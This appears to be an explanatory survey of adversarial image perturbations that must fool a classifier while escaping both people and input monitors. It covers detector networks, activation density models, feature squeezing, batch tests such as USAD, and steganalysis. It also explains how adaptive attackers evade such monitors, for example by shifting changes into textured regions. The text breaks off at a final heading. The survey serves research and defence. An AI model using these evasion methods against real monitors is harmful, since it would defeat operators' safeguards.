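# Adversarial perturbations that must escape both human perception and machine input monitors

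## The three conditions a hidden perturbation must meet

An adversarial perturbation is a change an attacker makes to an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer or one the attacker wants. Researchers demonstrated the effect on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an efficient way to compute such changes for neural networks and simpler models, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST. In image recognition, the change is often too small for a person to notice.

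Some systems have an input monitor, a program or circuit that checks inputs, or the model's reaction to them, and raises an alarm when they look abnormal. When people also see or hear the input, an attacker who wants to stay hidden must meet three conditions at once. The perturbation must make the model err, go unnoticed by people, and not set off the monitor's alarm.

### From the world to an action

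A paper ballot is a useful example because people handle it before any machine reads it. A printer produces the blank form and a voter fills in a bubble. A scanner turns the paper into a grid of grey values, software locates and crops each bubble, and a classifier decides whether the bubble is blank or filled, which determines the count. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) studied this process in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, using common research models, not ones that US elections use.

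A monitor on this path would sit between the cropping step and the classifier, or beside the classifier. The voter sees ink on paper at reading distance, while the monitor receives a crop of 40 by 50 pixels that no person normally looks at. The steps in between alter the perturbation, so it has to escape notice in two different versions. Kamal and colleagues printed and scanned 144,000 perturbed images and found that the types of perturbation that worked best on the digital files were not the best after printing and scanning. They also required that a voter who looked the ballot over would not think that somebody had already filled it in or tampered with it. When a camera captures a perturbation on a physical object, the perturbation also has to survive changes of distance, angle and lighting.

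An attacker can also add the perturbation later. *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) distinguishes an attacker who supplies the input from one who intercepts someone else's input on its way to the classifier. If the attacker intercepted the input after the scanner, printing would not degrade the perturbation, and the voter would not see it because the paper would be unchanged. The perturbation would still have to get past the monitor.

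The response to an alarm depends on the system. Miller and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should slow down, pull over and wait for instructions, and that a hospital should take a new scan before anyone attempts a diagnosis. An alarm can also send the input to a person for review. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that steal passwords) that passes pages it can't classify with confidence to human analysts.

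### The attacker's problem

The usual definition of a successful attack has no monitor in it. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, state it as three requirements: the model classifies the original input correctly, it classifies the changed input differently, and the distance between the two inputs is below some limit. With a monitor present, the attacker's problem gains a second limit:

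$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(x,\,x+\delta)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad s(x+\delta)\le\tau$$

Here *x* is the original input, *δ* the perturbation, *f* the model and *y* the correct answer. *L* is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. *P* is how different the changed input appears to people, and *ε* is the largest difference they will accept. *s* is the monitor's anomaly score, and the monitor raises an alarm when *s* exceeds the threshold *τ*. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer would instead minimise the loss for that answer, under the same two limits.

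Adding a limit can never help the attacker, since every perturbation that satisfies both limits also satisfies each one alone. How much harder the attack becomes depends on the overlap between the changes that people miss and the changes that get low anomaly scores. If the changes that people miss also score low, the monitor makes the attack no harder. If they score high, there may be no solution.

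The two limits also differ because *P* compares the changed input with the original, whereas the monitor usually has no original and scores only the input it receives. People seldom have the original either. For this reason, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that much of the field had set the human limit too strictly. They distinguish a change that nobody can tell from the original, a change that preserves the content, and an input that only has to look unsuspicious. Viewers of a pirated boxing match will tolerate odd cropping as long as they can follow the fight. A person in disguise only has to look unsuspicious to a guard, who has no undisguised face for comparison. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where the attacker needed an indistinguishable change, but found no compelling example.

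Later evidence from actual attacks also supports this. Researchers identified 100 adversarial web pages among 4,600 that the phishing detector had marked as uncertain. Vassilev and colleagues report that the attackers used cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation. Indistinguishability is still worth studying as the hardest version of the human limit, but *P* should reflect what the people present would find odd.

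### Why people and monitors notice different things

People recognise what an input shows, such as a dog or a road sign, and notice what stands out. A monitor instead calculates a number, which may describe the statistics of the input, the behaviour of the model or the physical consistency of several readings.

The monitor in Corbino's *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) adds up the squared brightness differences between neighbouring pixels and divides the sum by the image's overall pixel energy. In a natural photograph, those differences occur mainly at the edges of objects, while a typical adversarial perturbation spreads them over the whole picture. Corbino tested the monitor on a photograph of peppers, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. The clean image scored 0.023. A one-step attack raised the score to 0.094, and a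 stronger attack in many small steps raised it to 0.045. A smooth ripple with the same maximum change left the score within 1% of its clean value. The test covers one image and one model, so it gives no error rates, but it does show that the monitor responds to how sharply a change varies between neighbouring pixels and hardly at all to its maximum size.

Since the two watchers respond to different properties, four outcomes are possible.

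| Who notices | Everyday example | Why |
|---|---|---|
| People and monitor | A bag over a stop sign | Drivers see the bag. A monitor that compares the camera with a road map finds a sign missing. |
| People only | A T-shirt with a speed-limit sign on it | Anyone can tell it is a shirt. The sign is a clean, ordinary picture of a sign, and the model recognises it with confidence. |
| Monitor only | The faint yellow dots that many colour laser printers add to a page | Readers overlook them. A program that searches the scan finds a regular pattern. |
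| Neither | A photograph from a slightly tilted phone | People see the same dog and the image statistics barely change, yet the tilt can change the model's answer. |

Only the last row meets all three conditions. The bag and shirt examples come from Gilmer and colleagues, who point out that covering a stop sign or knocking it over takes far less skill than computing a subtle perturbation. An attacker who does not mind being noticed has little reason to stay within the human limit.

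Which row an input belongs to depends on the monitor as well as the input. The road-map monitor in the first row might well catch the T-shirt too. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, measured an extreme version of this dependence by reversing the usual problem, making large changes to images while keeping the model's answer correct. The model still classified small photographs of animals and vehicles correctly, with almost complete confidence, after they had been turned into coloured noise. A second network, which Borji used as a rough substitute for human viewers, recognised 48.5% of the most heavily changed images, and a pilot with five people also found a gap. Monitors that relied on the model's confidence, or on a related "energy" score, flagged none of the images, while a monitor that measured how far the model's internal activity lay from its normal range flagged all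 of them. These are not successful attacks in the usual sense, because the model made no error, but they show that an image can be badly degraded for people and still pass a monitor that measures the wrong quantity.

The opposite case, in which a perturbation escapes people but not the monitor, has a longer history. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detection network to an image classifier and found that it could detect perturbations designed to be barely visible to people. Miller and colleagues proposed the general hypothesis that machines can detect changes people cannot perceive. It is less clear whether this holds against an attacker who plans for the monitor.

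### Norms as stand-ins for perception

Nobody can write down *P* exactly, so researchers replace it with a measure of distortion that a computer can evaluate. The two most common are the Euclidean norm and the maximum-change norm, which engineers write as L2 and L∞:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}\qquad\qquad\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

Each *δᵢ* is the change to one pixel value, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image by one step, or 1/255, gives a maximum change of 0.004 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.5. Changing only one pixel, from black to white, gives a similar Euclidean norm of about 1.7, but the maximum change is 1, which is 255 times as large. A third measure, L0, counts the pixels that differ.

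The maximum-change norm became popular partly because digital sensors round their readings and so ignore very small differences. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice" and notes that human observers also respond to how many pixels change. Habit was also a major reason. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found pixel norms in 27. Half of the 27 used them because other papers did, and a fifth assumed that they matched human vision well.

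Large changes in pixel values can be hard to see, and small ones can be easy to see. A slight rotation or shift of an image, for example, is hard to see but changes almost every pixel value. In two examples that Sharif and colleagues discuss, the Euclidean norm of such a change is at least 15.8, out of a possible 55.4 for images of that size.

Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to name what they saw in pictures, to test whether images close to the originals by a norm also look like them. People were right 93% of the time on unaltered images of objects. At a Euclidean distance of 6 from the originals, they were right 89% of the time on images built to fool the model while staying close in appearance, but only 57% of the time on images built to mislead people too. When the limit was on the maximum change to any pixel, the three figures were 91%, 79% and 36%. That limit was 0.1, or about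 25 steps, well above the 8 steps that many later studies use, and the pictures were thumbnails. The results show that a norm limit can permit changes that mislead people, but not that every attack within the limit looks wrong.

In recent studies, people detected changes of the same size more reliably in photographs of birds than in photographs of faces. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people whether bird photographs had been altered. Most missed changes of one or two steps, a majority spotted changes of four, and over 80% spotted changes of eight. A change of one step was enough to cut the accuracy of an undefended bird classifier from 73.72% to 0.15%. For photographs of faces, volunteers in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) did no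 better than chance at four steps and reached only 60.8% accuracy at eight.

The attack method also affects how noticeable a perturbation is. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people looked at images from four attack methods, all with a maximum change of 16 steps, and picked the half that seemed most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method and about 30% of those from each of two others. Every image had been altered, so these percentages rank the methods against each other and are not detection rates. Participants in all of these studies also knew to look for alterations, unlike someone glancing at a road sign.

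A newer kind of stand-in for human judgement compares the internal activity that two images produce in a neural network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses one such measure, LPIPS, on the grounds that true perceptual distance cannot be computed efficiently and that LPIPS tracks human judgements well. But LPIPS is itself a neural network, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) examines how imperceptible perturbations can reverse its results. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, is more careful than most. It reports LPIPS values for each level of maximum change but does not call any of the perturbations imperceptible, because a low value shows only that the measured distortion is low. Calling a change imperceptible requires showing it to people and reporting the viewing conditions.

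### Error rates and what the attacker knows

A monitor's true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold *τ* raises both rates. The designer commonly picks a tolerable false positive rate first, then uses a set of clean inputs to find the threshold that gives it. Borji set each threshold so that 5% of clean images would be flagged. Those images had not been used to fit the monitor, since reusing the fitting images makes the false positive rate look lower than it is.

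An attack succeeds only if the same perturbed image meets all three conditions. Suppose that 90 of 100 perturbed images fool the model and the monitor flags 80 of those 90. That leaves ten successful attacks, minus any that a person would notice. A paper that reports only the 90 leaves out the other two conditions.

A true positive rate also means little without a statement of what the attacker knew about the model and, separately, about the monitor. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), a review of detection methods, calls an attacker who knows the model but is unaware of the monitor "zero knowledge", even though such an attacker may have every parameter of the model. A perfect-knowledge attacker, who is adaptive in the full sense, also knows the monitor's design, training data and output, and shapes the perturbation accordingly. The review also describes an intermediate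 attacker who knows the type of monitor and which features it uses, and has to estimate the rest.

Some attackers can only query the system, sending inputs and observing the responses. This can be enough against a classifier alone, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A monitor is harder to query because, as Metzen and colleagues note, its output usually stays inside the system, while the classifier's answer goes to the user. But attackers can infer from some reactions, such as a refused login or a car pulling over, that something raised an alarm.

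The result can depend on whether the attacker accounts for the monitor. The monitor of internal activity flagged every one of Borji's images when the attacker ignored it. When Borji let the attacker take the monitor into account, the images evaded it and the attack succeeded as often as before.

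## How input monitors find changes that people miss

To change a model's answer, a perturbation too faint for people to see must grow into a large difference in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to the next. Metzen and colleagues recount one explanation for this growth, which is that many small changes add up. A unit in the first layer multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has about 150,000 values, and if each moves one step in the direction that raises the sum, the total can rise a lot. Critics reply that the unit's normal activation also grows with the size of the image, so the relative effect need not be large.

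Whatever its cause, the growth can leave traces inside the model, and most of the monitors below check for those traces. Monitors that score only the pixels, such as Corbino's, are closer to steganalysis, the detection of weak hidden changes in images, sound or other media.

### Detector networks

Metzen and colleagues trained an image classifier in the usual way and then froze it. They made an adversarial copy of every training image and trained a small second network to tell the copies from the originals. This detector branches off from a middle layer of the classifier, so it receives that layer's activations rather than the image. It outputs an estimated probability that the image was attacked, which serves as the anomaly score.

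Metzen and colleagues tested their detector on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. Half of the test images were clean and half were attacked, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% for attacks that cut it below 10%. They report that none of the changes was visible.

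One proposed explanation is that an attacked image lies slightly outside the region that natural images occupy, in the direction of a nearby class boundary. A small network can learn such directions only if attacks use them consistently, and the results suggest that the attacks of the time did.

A detector can fail on attacks that differ from its training examples. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on a one-step attack was right 89% of the time against that attack, but only 61% of the time against DeepFool, which searches for the shortest route to another class. Detectors trained on large changes also did poorly on smaller ones, although the reverse worked fairly well. In one case training failed and the detector did no better than chance, yet a detector trained on a stronger version of the same attack reached 78%, so the changes were detectable.

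*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) re-tested ten monitors with a more careful attack, the Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack. On CIFAR-10, one of these monitors, a detector network, caught 81% of the adversarial images but also flagged 28% of the clean ones, even though the attacker did not know about the monitor. Miller and colleagues used these figures as the baseline to beat.

Recent detectors still learn from attacked examples, but researchers now routinely test whether they also work on attacks they weren't trained on. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses CLIP-style models, which score how well a picture matches a written description. After training on one attack, the detector also separated clean from attacked images well for four others, on three image collections and with three versions of the underlying model.

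*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) converts a model's activations into a long list of features, few of which are active for any one image, and looks for features that respond to attacks. Its tests cover unfamiliar attacks and image collections, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of about 2%. This allows a fairer comparison than the 2017 accuracy figures, which combined missed attacks with false alarms.

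### Density models of activations

A monitor can also learn what normal activations look like from clean images alone. Miller and colleagues recorded the activations that clean training images produced and fitted a probability density to those of each class. The densities give the likelihood of a new image's activations if it were a clean image of a cat, a dog and so on.

Suppose that an attacker perturbs a photograph of a dog until the model answers "cat". Miller and colleagues expected the activations to be too unusual for a cat and, at the same time, too typical of a dog. A single score captures both signs, the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

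$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{c}P_c\,\ln\frac{P_c}{Q_c}$$

In the basic version, the sum covers two classes: the model's answer and the most likely alternative according to the densities. *Q* holds the model's probabilities for these classes, and *P* holds the probabilities calculated from the densities. In an invented example, the model assigns the attacked dog image 0.99 for "cat" and 0.01 for "dog", while the densities give 0.30 and 0.70. The score is then about 2.6. For a real cat image with the same model probabilities, but 0.98 and 0.02 from the densities, the score is about 0.004.

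The need to hide changes from people may even help this monitor. An attacker who wants people to still see an ordinary dog has to leave most of the dog unchanged, and Miller and colleagues argue that this tends to keep the activations close to those of a dog. An older density monitor checked only whether the activations were unusual for the predicted class. It failed badly against the CW attack on CIFAR-10, scoring 80% of the attacked images as more normal than their originals.

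Miller and colleagues' best version takes the highest score from three layers and models activations in pairs, so that a disturbance in a few units is not lost among hundreds of normal ones. It detected 81% of CW attacks at a false positive rate of 12%, less than half the detector network's rate. At a false positive rate of 28%, it detected 96%. These attacks were not designed to evade the monitor.

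Many of the false alarms come from clean images that the model misclassifies. At a threshold where the monitor flagged 12% of clean images, it flagged 19% of the misclassified ones, because the model's wrong answers on clean images also conflict with the densities. The monitor also had trouble detecting the weakest perturbations, though these fooled the classifier in only 31% of attempts.

A density or distance monitor that works on one kind of network may not work on another. In Borji's main experiment, the activation monitor that caught all of the most degraded images monitored a ResNet-18, a convolutional network, which processes an image through small local filters. On a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to each other, the same type of monitor never caught more than half, again at a false positive rate of 5%. It used the single vector that summarises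 the whole image, where the abnormality was much weaker.

### Comparing answers before and after a transformation

If a perturbation depends on fine details, removing those details should change the model's answer back. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, built a monitor on this idea. It runs the model on the original input and on a simplified copy, and scores the difference between the two sets of class probabilities:

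$$s(x)=\sum_c\big|f_c(x)-f_c(q(x))\big|$$

Here *q* is the simplification and *f_c* is the probability that the model gives to class *c*. The score is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 2 if no class gets any probability in both. The monitor doesn't require attacked examples, access to activations, or changes to the model.

Xu and colleagues simplified images in two ways. The first reduces the number of brightness levels. With eight levels instead of 256, pixel values of 118 and 122 both become 109, so the four-step difference disappears. Rounding can also enlarge a four-step change, since 126 becomes 109 while 130 becomes 146. The monitor therefore relies on most pixels not lying near a rounding boundary. The second way is smoothing. Median smoothing, for example, replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes a lone white dot on a dark background.

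The table below shows the calculation for four images, using invented probabilities for the classes stop sign, speed limit and yield sign, in that order. The monitor takes the larger of the two scores and compares it with a threshold of 0.5.

| Image | Model's answer | With fewer brightness levels | With median smoothing | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | 0.89, 0.07, 0.04 | 0.06 | No |
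| Stop sign with a faint change to every pixel | 0.04, 0.93, 0.03 | 0.71, 0.24, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 1.38 | Yes |
| Stop sign with a strong change to a few pixels | 0.06, 0.90, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.87, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.50 | Yes |
| Clean stop sign, badly faded | 0.55, 0.38, 0.07 | 0.24, 0.68, 0.08 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.08 | 0.62 | Yes |

In the second row, the model classifies the attacked sign as a speed limit with 93% confidence. Rounding removes most of the perturbation and raises the probability of a stop sign from 0.04 to 0.71. A driver would see a stop sign in both versions, but the three probabilities change by 0.67, 0.69 and 0.02, which add up to 1.38, well over the threshold.

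In the third row, rounding leaves a few strongly changed pixels as they were and only smoothing removes them, so one simplification is not enough. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that the experiments showed the same pattern, with reduced brightness levels working well against changes spread over the image and less well against changes to a few pixels. The last row is a false alarm. The model had low confidence in its original answer for the faded sign, so a harmless simplification changed that answer.

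By combining several simplifications, Xu and colleagues detected 98% of attacked images of handwritten digits and 85% of attacked photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, at a false positive rate of about 5%. None of the eleven attacks they used was designed to evade the monitor, and the researchers largely left adaptive attackers to later work. The approach has lasted and spread to other media, including speech, where the monitor WaveGuard compares transcripts in the same way.

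Any change that survives the simplification will pass the monitor. The monitor should not flag the T-shirt with a speed-limit sign on it, because the sign is still recognizable when blurred. An attacker can also make a faint perturbation more likely to survive. *VALD* (2026) evaluates a multi-stage monitor for models that describe images in words, including LLaVA, MiniGPT and Qwen3-VL. One of its three test attacks crops the image while computing the perturbation, so that the perturbation still works against common defences. A monitor that only cropped and compared would probably find little difference.

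New monitors are still compared with feature squeezing. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which proposes another monitor based on quantisation (rounding values to a limited set), uses feature squeezing as one of six baselines on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The paper also reports a useful combined measure, which counts a clean image as a success only if it passes the monitor and is labelled correctly, and an attacked image only if the monitor stops it. A monitor that flagged every image would catch every attack but have no successes on clean images.

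A monitor that tries only a few simplifications of an input can miss an attack that another simplification would have exposed. It can avoid this gap by calculating a distance within which no change to the input can alter the model's answer. If the model's top class leads the runner-up by a margin *m*, and that lead can shrink by at most *L* per unit of Euclidean distance, then no change smaller than *m/L* can alter the answer. A successful perturbation of size *ε* moves the image across a class boundary, so the attacked image is at most *ε* from that boundary, and its *m/L* is at most *ε*. A monitor that flags every input with *m/L* up to *ε* therefore catches every successful attack of that size, even by attackers who know exactly how the monitor works.

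*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) applies this reasoning and proves a 100% true positive rate on a special network for which *L* is known exactly. For ordinary networks, *L* has to be estimated. The monitor still reached 100% in experiments on all three image collections, including ImageNet, but its detection is not proven for every image.

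The monitor can also flag clean images by mistake, since they too can lie near a boundary. The false positive rate rises steadily with the size of attack the monitor has to cover, because it has to treat a wider band of inputs as suspicious. If people would notice any change larger than *ε*, the monitor only has to cover changes up to *ε*, and the defender can keep the band narrow.

### Tests on a batch of inputs

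All of these monitors evaluate one input at a time. A two-sample test instead compares a batch of recent inputs with a reference set of clean ones to check whether both could have come from the same distribution. It gives one score for the whole batch, so an alarm does not identify which inputs were attacked.

*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test. It searches a large family of functions for the one whose average differs most between two sets of images, and uses that difference as the distance between the sets. For handwritten digits, the distance between clean test images and the training images was 0.105. A one-step attack raised it to 0.281, or to 0.603 with larger changes. An attack that altered about 20 pixels per image raised it only to 0.14, and one that altered a single pixel left it at 0.1. Mirroring the clean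 digits gave 0.306, so a large distance indicates unusual images but not necessarily an attack.

The test usually detected attacks reliably with batches of 50 attacked inputs, but it needed 100 for the 20-pixel attack. It missed the single-pixel attack, which targeted a decision tree, even with 500. The same paper also describes a classifier that judges inputs individually, using an extra "outlier" class trained on attacked examples. It caught more than 80% of attacked examples, but it is close to a detector network and depends on its training examples in the same way.

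The encouraging batch results did not extend to the CW attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* repeated the MMD test with this attack on CIFAR-10 and found that it failed even with all 10,000 test images. Because MMD is one of the most powerful general tests of its kind, the paper concluded that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples without significant modification.

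### USAD

In *USAD* (June 2026), Zhou, Tian and colleagues argue that maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the wrong property. It responds mainly to a shift in the average of the activations, but attacked images can keep nearly the same average while their activations are more scattered, or more tightly packed, than those of clean images. The paper's monitor reads the activations just before the classifier's final decision and replaces MMD with two other measurements.

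The first is the spread of the batch. If *k* is a similarity between the activations of two images, running from 0 to 1, the spread of a set *Z* of *n* images is

$$V(Z)=1-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(z_i,z_j)$$

and the monitor takes the squared difference between the spread of the batch and that of the clean reference set. For the second measurement, it adds random noise to each image several times and records how the activations vary. A small perturbation often leaves an image only just across a class boundary, where a little noise can disturb the activations more than it would for a clean image. USAD combines the two measurements and gives less weight to whatever they share.

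To set the threshold, the monitor pools the batch with the reference images, splits the pool at random many times and recalculates the score for each split. It raises an alarm if the original split scores higher than about 95% of the random ones. When the batch is clean and comes from the same source as the reference set, the original split is no different from a random one, so the false positive rate is at most 5%.

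The table gives the share of attacked CIFAR-10 batches that the tests flagged. Every image in these batches was attacked, with a maximum change of four steps. The earlier test is SAMMD, an improved form of MMD that also uses activations.

| Images in the batch | SAMMD | USAD | USAD, attacker knows the monitor | Spread alone, attacker knows the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.2% | 100% | 81.8% | 18.6% |
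| 20 | 48.6% | 100% | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 50 | 83.2% | 100% | 100% | 61.4% |

The attacker in the last two columns had full access to the classifier and the monitor, and looked for perturbations that raised the classifier's error while lowering the monitor's score. Against an ordinary attack, the spread measurement alone flagged every batch of ten. The informed attacker could largely restore a normal spread, but found it harder to make the images respond normally to noise. These results are strong for a monitor of this type, though the attack took only five optimisation steps, and one with more steps might do better.

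Smaller perturbations are harder to find, and how hard depends on the model. Most people missed changes of a single step in Redgrave and Czajka's bird photographs. With changes of that size, USAD flagged 22% to 81% of batches of 50 on a ResNet-18, depending on the attack. On ImageNet photographs, it flagged 14% to 75% with a ResNet-50, another convolutional network, but every batch from all five attacks with a vision transformer. Borji's activation monitor had more trouble with transformers than with convolutional networks, so neither type of network is easier to monitor in general.

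An attacker can also hide attacked images among other users' images. A batch of only ten attacked images set off the alarm every time. When Zhou and colleagues made the changes twice as large but mixed ten attacked images into a batch of 1,000, the alarm went off only 6.7% of the time, hardly more often than for clean batches. At 100 attacked images in 1,000, it went off 96.1% of the time.

By their analysis, a monitor needs roughly four times as many images when the attacked share halves. This rule applies to the effective number of images, *nm/(n+m)*, where *n* is the size of the reference set and *m* the size of the batch. With 100 reference images, the effective number stays below 100 however large the batch gets, so the reference set has to grow too.

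USAD can also react to harmless changes. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of clean photographs similar to CIFAR-10, the noise measurement flagged 7.8% of batches and the spread measurement 9.8%, instead of the intended 5%. When the thresholds were raised so that only 1% of these batches caused an alarm, USAD still detected over 99% of attacked batches at a maximum change of four steps. An operator with clean examples of the expected changes could make the same adjustment.

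A batch test suits the provider of an online service, who sees many inputs and can slow down a suspicious account or send its traffic to a person for review. A car cannot wait to see nine more altered signs before reacting to the first, though its camera takes many frames of the same sign. In a small test on two kinds of video, USAD compared clips of 40 frames and detected 81.5% of the attacked ones without a false alarm. After an alarm, the monitor can rank the images by how much each contributed to the score, so an operator knows which to check first. The guarantee on false alarms applies only to the batch as a whole, and Zhou and colleagues suggest passing its images to a single-input monitor to find the attacked ones.

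## Images: less detectable changes can be larger changes

Steganography hides a message in an ordinary file, such as a photograph, so that nobody suspects it is there. A common method is to change many pixel values by about one level. A steganalyst, who looks for hidden messages, has to tell these photographs from untouched ones without having the originals, and an input monitor is usually in the same position. The inventors of the one-step attack on image classifiers called adversarial perturbations "accidental steganography", and *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) starts from that remark.

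People who hide messages in images have always had to evade detectors, and they learned that the size of a change is a poor guide to how easily a statistical test finds it. A faint change in a smooth sky can be easy to detect, while a larger change in grass is hidden by the natural variation. An attacker can likewise make a perturbation harder to detect statistically by avoiding the sky and changing the grass more, even though this increases the total distortion.

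### Finding pixels that do not fit their surroundings

One of the simplest methods of steganalysis predicts each pixel's value from its eight neighbours. It adds half the value of each pixel above, below and beside it, then subtracts a quarter of the value of each pixel at the corners. In a patch of sky where every neighbour has the value 200, the prediction is 200. If an attacker has raised the middle pixel to 201, the residual, or difference between the actual and predicted values, is 1. Grass produces residuals of several units even without an attack, so a change of 1 is hard to detect there.

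*Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2018) turned this method into an input monitor. The monitor weights each residual in proportion to 1/(5+σ²), where σ² is the variance of the surrounding pixel values. If the variance is 1 in the sky and 25 in the grass, a residual of one step counts five times as much in the sky as in the grass. The anomaly score is the average of the weighted residuals.

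On handwritten digits, with the threshold set at the highest score of any clean training image, the monitor flagged no clean test images. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1, the monitor caught none of the attacks on an ordinary classifier. It caught 53% at 0.10, 98% at 0.15 and all of them at 0.20. Larger changes were easier to detect here because the attacker only made them stronger, without looking for places where they would stand out less.

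Schöttle and colleagues explain this by the different aims of the two fields. Someone who hides a message tries to make the altered image resemble an untouched one. An ordinary attack on a classifier only pushes an image towards the wrong class, and pushing harder moves it further from natural images.

Liu and colleagues used two more detailed descriptions of an image, both from steganalysis. SPAM records how the difference between one pixel and the next depends on the two differences before it. It covers differences from −3 to 3, so three in a row have 343 possible combinations. Straight and diagonal directions are recorded separately, which gives 686 numbers per image. The Spatial Rich Model (SRM) calculates residuals with 45 predictors and counts which values occur next to each other, which gives 34,671 numbers. A statistical classifier then learns to separate attacked images from clean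 ones.

Liu and colleagues tested these detectors on ImageNet photographs, with attacks on an older network, VGG-16. For a one-step attack that changed each pixel value by at most two levels, the SRM detector correctly identified 98% of the attacked images and 98% of the clean ones. It was less accurate against the CW attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the network, catching 91% of the attacked images and wrongly flagging 12% of the clean ones. They then simulated attacks on each image to find the pixels an attacker would probably change, and gave those pixels more weight. This raised the detection rate to 93% and reduced false alarms to 8%.

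Liu and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same attack, so these results do not show how well a detector would handle an attack it wasn't trained on. They suggested running a series of detectors, one for each well-known attack. They also pointed out that their monitor is not a neural network, so an attacker could not directly use the usual methods for fooling one. They left open how else an attacker might evade the monitor.

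### The cost of changing a pixel

Steganographers assign each pixel a cost, which expresses how much a change there adds to the risk of detection. In one version, the cost of changing a pixel by *ℓ* steps is

$$w(\ell)=\frac{\ell^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where *σ²* is the local variance, an estimate of the noise and fine texture around the pixel. The formula derives from a statistical model of images that Sedighi, Cogranne and Fridrich (2016) developed in *Content-Adaptive Steganography by Minimizing Statistical Detectability*. In the model, a pixel differs from its predicted value by a random amount that follows a bell curve centred on 0, with variance *σ²*. Changing the pixel by *ℓ* moves the centre of the curve to *ℓ*.

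In the sky, the curve of clean pixel values is narrow, so a shift of one step moves much of it to values that clean pixels seldom have. In grass, the curve is wide, and the shifted curve overlaps almost completely with the original. The detectability of the shift is measured as exactly twice the KL divergence between the two curves. These measurements can be added across pixels if the noise is independent from pixel to pixel.

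Suppose a one-step change in the sky moves the classifier twice as far towards a wrong answer as a one-step change in the grass. Five such changes in the sky then have the same effect as ten in the grass.

| | Five changes in the sky | Ten changes in the grass |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each change | 1 step | 1 step |
| Local variance | 1 | 25 |
| Squared distortion | 5 × 1² = 5 | 10 × 1² = 10 |
| Detectability cost | 5 × 1²/1 = 5 | 10 × 1²/25 = 0.4 |

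An attacker who wants to avoid detection would choose the grass over the sky. This doubles the squared distortion but lowers the detectability score by more than 90%. If the model of the noise is right, a defender who knew exactly which pixels to check, and for what change, could detect 72% of the sky perturbations at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 16% of the grass perturbations. The attacker could even enlarge each change in the grass to about 3.5 steps, for a squared distortion of 125, before the detectability score reached 5, the same as in the sky.

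The same reasoning applies to a whole image. An attacker who wants to keep distortion low changes each pixel in proportion to the classifier's sensitivity there, while one who wants to keep detectability low changes it in proportion to the sensitivity multiplied by the local variance. The two perturbations can look quite different. For the same effect on the classifier, the second is never smaller than the first, at least while the classifier responds in proportion to the changes.

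The cost is reliable only if *σ²* is estimated well. *Detectability-based JPEG steganography modeling the processing pipeline* attributes the weak performance of variance-based costs in JPEG files to poor variance estimates. The software that turns a camera's raw data into a picture also makes the noise in neighbouring pixels dependent. An attacker can use this dependence as well.

### A test on photographs

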